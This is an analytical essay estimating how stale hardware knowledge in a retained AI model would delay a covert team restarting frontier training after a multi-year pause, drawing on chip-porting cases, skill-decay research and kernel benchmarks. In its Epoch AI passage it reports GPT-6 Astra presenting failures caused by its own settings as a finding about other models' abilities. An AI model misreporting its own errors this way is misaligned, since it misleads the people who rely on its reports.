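Hume needed a new test that Opus 4.5 couldn't pass, and tried two ideas. The first was based on a difficult TPU kernel Hume had written, which swapped the rows and columns of a table without too many reads hitting the same part of memory at once. Opus 4.5 avoided the swap by rearranging the rest of the calculation. When Hume blocked that route, the model solved the problem after getting more time to think. Engineers have struggled with this problem on many kinds of chips, so Hume thinks the model had plenty of training data to draw on.

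The second idea was to use puzzles like those in Zachtronics games, in which players program imaginary machines with very few instructions. In one of the games, each chip holds about ten instructions and can store one or two numbers. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume gave it. Colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than Hume could still beat the model on the wider set, which became the new hiring test.

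Most new accelerators are more like the table problem, because they pose old difficulties in a new form. A retained model should have an advantage over many engineers on these chips, but it could lose that advantage on a chip with a radically different design.

Hume's results stop at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and newer models may well solve the puzzles. Models have made a lot of progress on unfamiliar problems since then. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules players have to work out by trying things. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of the levels. The games are much simpler than an accelerator, but the result makes it risky to assume that people will keep their lead on unfamiliar hardware. Running Hume's puzzles on the models of late 2026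 would be an inexpensive way to check.

### Anthropic's port to the MI355X

Anthropic has also used Claude to move its own software to a real chip. In *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, Downing (2026) reports the company's claim that Claude Mythos Preview got prompt processing for one model running on AMD's MI355X in about three days, writing almost all the kernels on its own. Anthropic says such work can take up to 12 months.

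Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, had told a similar story at an AMD conference in July 2026. According to 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the team had expected a big project, but one engineer set Claude to work on a single rack supplied by AMD and left it running over a weekend. By Monday, a graph showed that performance had kept climbing. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, identifies Brown as the person who ran Claude. The July and November accounts probably describe the same work, though the July account covers all the software for running a model and the November account only prompt processing.

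#### How unfamiliar the chip was

The model probably knew something about the MI355X. AMD launched the chip in June 2025, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is dated April 7, 2026. If the model's knowledge cutoff came two to five months before that date, as with the current Claude models, the chip had been public for five to eight months at the cutoff. AMD also kept the previous generation's basic method of stacking and joining the chip's parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs*.

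AMD's software also gave Claude a lot to work from. ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, has a programming interface that closely follows Nvidia's, so a model that knows CUDA already knows much of ROCm. Zuhair reports in *The “Famous” Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA’s CUDA Backend* that Claude moved one body of CUDA code to ROCm in half an hour, but doubts that this would work for complex kernels. Shan and colleagues point out that AMD publishes the source code of its compiler and most of its kernels, which they think suits AI agents well. An agent can look up how AMD's own engineers solved a problem on the same chip.

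AMD's software has not fully caught up with Nvidia's. Shan and colleagues, who once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap, now give it a great chance, but they found that its automated testing still lagged badly. For one common way of running models over AMD's network cards, the automated tests covered none of what Nvidia's did. Claude may therefore have had to work around some faults. Even so, the port is much better evidence of how fast a model can do a long engineering job than of how well it handles a chip it has never read about.

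#### What the 12 months measure

Nobody timed a human team on the same job, and 12 months is the top of Anthropic's range. In related work, Modular (2025), whose software runs models on several makers' chips, tuned that software for the MI355X in 14 days. The software had worked on the chip at the first attempt, so the engineers could spend the time making it faster.

AMD's engineers have made similarly rapid improvements. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* records a 110-fold increase in output per GPU within 26 days for one large model. The increase was so large mostly because the first version ran badly. In SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*, output for another model rose 7.7-fold in 25 days. The AMD chips still trailed Nvidia's 72-GPU racks by a factor of about five, largely because most of the AMD setups used a single server.

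These teams started with working software, and they may have used AI themselves. Claude was about five times as fast as a human team if the right comparison is Modular's two weeks, and about 120 times as fast if it is a full year. That range is too wide for an analyst to use the "12 months to three days" ratio in an estimate of breakout time.

#### Why prompt processing is easier than training

A language model first processes the whole prompt, many tokens at once, and then writes its answer one token at a time. Anthropic's claim covers the first stage, which needs fast matrix multiplication and attention but doesn't change the weights.

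Training adds the backward pass, the exchange of gradients and the weight updates. It is also harder to check, because a new model has no earlier copy to compare with. Anthropic could compare the MI355X's output with that of the same model on other chips.

A chip can be good at running models long before it is good at training them. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) describes this gap for Amazon's Trainium chip. Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium for customers, but the chip used to be poorly suited to training research, because researchers constantly try new model designs and so need a much wider range of functions than a finished model does. Amazon is now rebuilding the software so that ordinary PyTorch training code can run on the chip. Zhang and colleagues report that Meta also ran finished models on AMD chips well before it used them for large-scale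 training.

Anthropic's next AMD chips may allow a better test of a model on new hardware. AMD announced in July that Anthropic, which was already using MI355Xs, would deploy up to two gigawatts of systems built around the MI455X. Shan and colleagues describe the MI455X's instruction set as completely different from the MI355X's and a clone of the one in Nvidia's Hopper chips. If they are right, a retained model's knowledge of Hopper might help more than its knowledge of older AMD chips. Anthropic could give the same MI455X job to Mythos Preview, its newest model and a few engineers who had never used the chip.

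### How engineers' skills age

Technical skills go out of date even for people who use them every day. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), the economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly employers' requirements changed in each occupation. They found that graduates in fields such as computer science and engineering start with a large pay advantage, which shrinks quickly as they gain experience. Many also move to occupations that change more slowly. Deming and Noray's explanation is that people learn new skills at work, but the loss of value in their older skills offsets some of that gain.

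Engineers kept away from frontier training would miss some of the learning that helps them keep up. But pay measures skill only indirectly, and analysts can't use it to work out how many months a good engineer would need to catch up.

Skills also fade when people don't use them. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of many earlier experiments and found that performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, that drop takes an average person to about the 8th percentile of the original group. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Much of this research concerns people who had only recently learned a task, so an engineer with ten years of experience would probably forget less. People also tend to relearn an old skill faster than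 they first learned it.

Human programmers also make mistakes by carrying over old habits. In *Here We Go Again* (2020), Nischal Shrestha and colleagues examined 450 questions that programmers had posted online about 18 programming languages. They found 276 cases in which knowledge of another language had led someone to a false assumption. A retained model makes a similar mistake when it writes old-style code for a new chip.

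Unlike an engineer's skills, a retained model's skills don't fade with disuse. Whether people have an advantage on the new chips depends on the terms of the pause. Under a deal like Plan A, thousands of engineers would program each new generation of chips as it arrived. Under a treaty that also restricts chip research, there would be fewer new chips to learn, and more engineers would leave the field.

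| Knowledge at the end of a long pause | Retained model | Engineers, if only training stopped | Engineers, if chip research stopped too |
|---|---|---|---|
| General methods | Unchanged | In regular use | Partly faded |
| Kernels for the latest chips | Missing | Current | Little has changed |
| Large training runs | As good as at the cutoff | Out of practice | Out of practice, with more retirements |

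In a pause that stopped only training, engineers would keep learning about new chips but forget some of what they knew about running a frontier training job. A model kept through the pause could supply what they had forgotten, and they could give it written notes on the new chips. Together they would probably restart training sooner than either could alone, so testing the model and the engineers separately could overestimate how long breakout would take.

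### Learning on the job

The strongest advantage of human engineers on a long project is that they keep what they learn. An engineer who spends three days on a strange network fault will recognize it next time and have a better idea of where to look for other faults. A frozen model's weights are the same after those three days, so only its written notes carry over to the next session.

In a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel compares teaching an AI model through written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. No student would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. Much of an engineer's skill may be just as hard to teach in writing, since experts often can't explain why one cause of a fault seems more likely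 than another.

One reply is that engineering lends itself to written instructions better than music does. The agents that programmed the RNGD relied on rules they had written down, and their entry finished seventh of 79. A context of a million tokens could also hold a year of one engineer's notes, since 2,000 words every working day comes to about 500,000 words, or 675,000 tokens. A team of ten would write too much to fit, so it would need a search tool for the notes, or could train the model further on them, which would change the weights after all.

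A company has to train each new engineer separately, whereas a useful note can reach every copy of a model within seconds. People also take a long time to master a chip. The best public attention kernels for the H100 and B200 took more than a year to appear.

But copying spreads mistakes as easily as good advice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, saw GPT-6 Astra make a mistake in a small experiment it ran on other models (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). GPT-6 Astra gave the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An agent that did the same on a new cluster might blame the interconnect in its notes for a fault in its own settings, and every copy that read the notes would start from that error.

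Epoch's later tests suggest that this was more than an isolated mistake. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the required quality and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

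Epoch's staff analyze AI and don't program chips, so the scores don't apply directly to chip programming. In the earlier round, Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Kernel work is unusually well defined, and an engineer can often calculate the best possible speed from the chip's specifications. Giving a model that figure can keep it from stopping at its first attempt, much as Hume's hint did with Opus 4.5.

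When a cluster trains 15% slower than expected, there are far fewer clues to the cause. Somebody has to decide whether to investigate the network, the data or the model's design, and a wrong choice may waste days. At the time of Opus 4.5, Hume described the remaining work of Anthropic's performance engineers as mostly hard debugging, system design, performance analysis, and working out how to check that systems are correct. A restarted training run would need a lot of that work.

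Agents also need hardware to test their ideas on. Shan and colleagues report that an AMD engineer used to need a couple of servers to develop software for running models across several machines. Now one engineer may direct dozens of agents, each of which needs GPUs, and AMD has too few test machines to benefit fully from them. A covert team with 1,000 chips would have the same problem once training began, because any chips its agents used for testing would be unavailable for the training run.

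## Estimating the delay that stale knowledge adds

The staleness delay is the time with the out-of-date model minus the time with an updated one. The retained advantage is the time with no model minus the time with the out-of-date one. Each time runs from the decision to restart until the team has the prohibited system. Much of this time is the same in every case, so it cancels in the subtraction. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that an open model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. A team with a perfectly informed model would also have to wait while the chips did that work.

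Extra work delays a project only if it falls on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. Suppose a team needs 90 days to install power and cooling, and can test code on a single chip in the meantime. If the kernels take 40 days with an updated model and 52 with an old one, the project finishes on the same day with either model. If the installation takes only 45 days, the 12 extra days of kernel work delay the project by seven days.

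The three cases below assume that a pause starts in January 2027 and that somebody breaks it in January 2032. The team's model has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, the date Anthropic gives for Claude Fable 5.2, so its knowledge is about five and a half years old by then.

### Old chips

If the team trains on chips from before the pause, it is fairly safe to assume that the staleness delay is close to zero. The model's information about the H100 and B200 is as good in 2032 as it was in 2026, and the team can use software archived from those years. An updated model's training data might include later bug reports, but only a few, because not many people would still be training on those chips.

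That assumption is less safe for the newest pre-pause chips. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's Rubin systems were only starting to reach customers. The training data of a model with a June 2026 cutoff would therefore include Rubin manuals and launch material but not customers' accounts of using the systems.

### New chips with public documents

This estimate starts from the 12 days that AI agents spent on the RNGD, which Chun measured on three kernels in one run. That was the length of a competition, not the shortest time in which agents could learn the chip. The average speedup rose from 7.52 to 9.29 in roughly the second half of the run, so at the halfway point the kernels were already about four-fifths as fast as their final versions. An updated model would also have needed some time to write them. Counting all 12 days as delay from stale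 knowledge is therefore too pessimistic, but a training run needs far more than three kernels.

The estimate also adds an assumed 60 days of extra work on the cluster. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that whether results transfer from one cluster to another is an empirical question. Nobody has timed an old model and an updated one on the same cluster.

A Swiss project gives some idea of what the 60 days would contain. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips. The campaign began in early 2025, the largest model's run took about three months, and the model came out in September. The engineers had to solve about a dozen technical problems, many of which appeared or became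 serious only at scale.

An old model could have recognized some of these problems. For example, a bug in Linux kept crashing machines during long jobs. Developers had reported and fixed it in 2022, but the newest version of Linux that the center had approved still contained it. Other problems came from recent software. Version R550 of Nvidia's driver introduced a feature that made performance unpredictable until R565 fixed the problem. A model trained before R550 would have had to find the cause by testing, while an updated model could have recommended turning the feature off.

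If a dozen problems each took the old model five extra days, and the team solved them one after another, the delay would total 60 days. The five days are a guess. The total may be too high for a cluster of this size, because the old model would know some of the answers and a team can work on several problems at once. A frontier cluster is much larger and might have more problems.

The closest real project that lasted about 60 days is OpenAI's work on its first chip, built for running models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the team used GPT-Astra to bring three open-weight models to high performance on the chip within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written code was 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Shan, Xie and Nanos add that the team started without any software for the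 chip and had worked with finished chips for only three months.

This shows that two months can be enough to make a new chip useful. But OpenAI's engineers had designed the chip themselves and had a simulator accurate to within 5%. They programmed it in Gluon, a language based on Triton, so GPT-Astra probably knew much of the style already. They also didn't have to exchange gradients or keep a months-long run stable.

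The 12 measured days and the 60 assumed days add up to a staleness delay of 72 days, which is about 7% of a three-year breakout target and 10% of a two-year one. A legal market in the new chips could shorten the delay, because the team could buy or rent a chip and write kernels for it before breaking the agreement. Only the cluster work would then remain on the critical path.

The target in *AI breakout time* is meant to ensure that breakout takes at least one year. If it took only one year, the same 72 days would be a fifth of the total.

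### New chips with documents and devices withheld

In the hardest case, the chip maker keeps its manuals confidential, and the team gets no chips to test on until it seizes or smuggles in a whole cluster. The team can't start learning the hardware before then, so all the time it spends learning adds to the delay.

In Tschand and colleagues' TPU test, each correct kernel took about 6.4 times as many attempts without documentation as with it. Multiplying the 12 days of kernel work by that ratio gives a rough estimate of 77 days. This assumes that time grows in proportion to attempts, which is probably pessimistic because agents can make many attempts in parallel. The estimate also assumes that the cluster work takes 120 days, twice as long as with public documents, which brings the total to 197 days.

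More attempts may not be enough, however. *Beyond Experience* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent can remember only what it has tried and rarely tries a mechanism it doesn't know. If the fastest way to load data on the new chip uses an instruction that appears only in a confidential manual, the agents might spend months improving the second-fastest way, and the training run would then start later and run more slowly.

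Most of the 197 days would come from the chip's secrecy rather than the model's age. An updated model trained on public text would know hardly more about the chip than the retained one, so a team using it would be delayed almost as long. An analyst could attribute the whole delay to stale knowledge only by comparing the retained model with one trained on the chip maker's private documents.

| Case | Learning the chip | Extra cluster work | Total delay | Share of a two-to-three-year target |
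|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chips | 0 days (assumed) | 0 days (assumed) | 0 days | 0% |
| New chips, public documents | 12 days (measured on three kernels) | 60 days (assumed) | 72 days | 7% to 10% |
| New chips, documents and devices withheld | 77 days (12 measured days times a measured ratio of attempts; using it for days is assumed) | 120 days (assumed) | 197 days | 18% to 27% |

### The retained advantage

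The value of keeping the model depends on how long the work would take without it, which nobody has measured either. This estimate assumes that getting the software and cluster ready takes 90 days with an updated model and 365 days with no model. The 365 days match the top of Anthropic's range for moving software to a new chip. With the old model and public documents, the work would take 90 + 72 = 162 days. Keeping the old model would therefore save 203 days, nearly three times the 72 days that its stale knowledge adds.

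These figures also limit the staleness delay. If the old model needed more than 365 days, the team would be faster without it, and a sensible team would stop using it. The delay therefore can't exceed 365 − 90 = 275 days unless the team fails to notice that the model is slowing it down. After five years without frontier training, human engineers might need much longer than a year, which would raise the limit.

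### How much depends on the cluster figure

The table keeps the 12 days for kernels and varies the extra cluster work from 30 to 365 days.

| Extra cluster work (assumed) | Staleness delay | Share of three years | Share of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 42 days | 4% | 6% |
| 60 days | 72 days | 7% | 10% |
| 150 days | 162 days | 15% | 22% |
| 365 days | 377 days | 34% | 52% |

Halving or doubling the 12 days, with the cluster work held at 60, gives a total of 66 or 84 days. That 18-day range is much smaller than the 335-day range from varying the cluster work, so measuring more precisely how quickly agents learn to write kernels would hardly improve the estimate.

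A thirty-day delay is plausible if most cluster problems can be fixed by changing settings. An Amazon agent found better settings for 128 B200s in about 6.4 hours, and OpenAI's team went from running 8 Jalapeño chips together to running 32 in eight days. Neither group ran a months-long training job on the resulting setup.

The longer figures come from people who were learning immature hardware. SemiAnalysis' *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* describes five months of testing AMD's MI300X for training, during which the analysts kept reporting bugs to AMD. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that in August 2025, 17 months after Nvidia announced Blackwell, nobody had yet completed a large-scale training run on Nvidia's first 72-GPU racks, because the software was still maturing and the racks had reliability problems.

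Those delays affected engineers whose knowledge was current, so they came mostly from the hardware being new. Stale knowledge would add to such delays only if someone had since published solutions that an updated model would know and a retained one would not. In a pause that bans frontier training, few people could legally publish such solutions, though operators running existing models on the new chips would still find and fix many faults in drivers and networks. A figure near 365 days therefore seems too high for staleness alone, although a cluster that nobody has trained on before could easily delay a team by a year.

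### Where estimates go wrong

GPT-5.2 scored 92% in CUDA and 14% in Ascend C, but the Ascend C score came from only four attempts per kernel, far fewer than a real project would make. The drop is therefore weak evidence of a lasting loss. Treating it as a proportional slowdown would give a much larger estimate, with a 60-day job taking 394 days.

A constant half-life is equally misleading, because some hardware changes reduce a model's performance much more than others. With a half-life of two years, only 15% of the model's useful knowledge would remain after five and a half years, whatever had changed in the hardware. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on successive additions to the instruction set of Arm processors. When Arm extended its existing vector instructions from SVE to SVE2, the agents' speed relative to expert code changed by no more than 6%. The later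 SME2 extension stores results in two-dimensional tiles, which requires a different way of programming. On SME2, three of the five models fell to less than half their earlier relative speed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed about level and Claude Opus 4.8 improved by 29%.

The half-life also counts every generation the model missed, but the team only has to learn the chip it will use. Missing five generations is no worse than missing one if the fifth works much like the chip the model knows.

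Kernel results can also make the delay look too short, because a test on one chip can miss problems that appear only when many chips work together. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026) explains that engineers sometimes need the whole production cluster to reproduce a failure. Even a modest increase in size can cause trouble. In *From Detection to Recovery*, a team training a 102-billion-parameter model on B200s saw throughput fall from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second when it grew the job from 16 servers to 60, and had to reorganize how it split the model among the chips.

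Many tests of "unfamiliar" chips use chips that the model may have read about. This is true of the RNGD and also of Arm's matrix extension. Researchers published a paper on programming the extension in 2024, before any of the models in Huang and colleagues' test came out. Such tests show how models cope with scarce information, but a 2026 model's training data would contain nothing about a chip designed in 2030.

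### A direct measurement

*KernelShift* is the closest existing evaluation to the one an analyst needs. It contains 99 kernels from real software. Where expert code exists for comparison, it gives agents matching tasks across hardware generations. In the main test, each agent can use its tools up to 40 times to compile, test or inspect its code on the real processor. The test hides the sizes of its inputs from the agents, which makes it harder to tailor a kernel to the test.

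Its documentation experiment also shows why speed alone is a poor measure of learning. On 20 SME2 kernels, Arm's documentation raised GPT-5.6-luna's average from 8% to 13% of the experts' speed, but the model had not learned to use the new instructions. Instead, 14 of its best kernels relied on Neon, Arm's older vector extension, up from 7. On a chip that still supports old instructions, a retained model could improve its score the same way without learning anything new about the hardware.

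Huang and colleagues didn't compare an old model with an updated copy of itself or time any engineers. They tested single processor cores, not accelerators. KernelGenBench, by Zang and colleagues, covers accelerators and uses one checking procedure for all six platforms, but it compares chips from different makers rather than successive generations.

A better test would start by freezing a capable open-weight model now, together with the software that runs it as an agent. Open weights matter because a company can retire a model that it alone controls. Each time a new generation of accelerators went on sale, researchers would then:

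1. Make an updated copy of the frozen model by training it further on text published since its cutoff.
2. Recruit experienced engineers who have never used the new chip, including some who have been away from training work for several years.
3. Assign them at random to work with the frozen model, with the updated copy, or with no model.
4. Give every team the same manuals, compiler and number of device-hours.
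5. Time how long each team takes to reach a fixed speed with correct results, and record which of the new instructions it uses.

The fourth step could follow KernelCraft's set-up, which *Contour* (2026) outlines. Each team should also do a similar task on a familiar chip for comparison. Each group would need several teams, since a single lucky idea can save days.

The results would fit directly into the two formulas. Repeating the test on each new generation would show whether the delay grows steadily or jumps when the programming model changes. A full five-year gap could not be tested before about 2032, but an open-weight model from 2024 could already be used to test a gap of more than two years. Its weaker general ability would limit how well the result applies to a frontier model.

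Kernel tests would be the cheaper half of this program. To replace the assumed 60 days with a measurement, the teams would also have to start a training job on several hundred new chips and keep it running. The researchers could plant faults, such as a mismatched driver, a slow link or a chip that returns wrong numbers, and measure how long each team takes to find them. A 30-day trial on 256 chips would use about 184,000 chip-hours per team. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $550,000, not counting the engineers.
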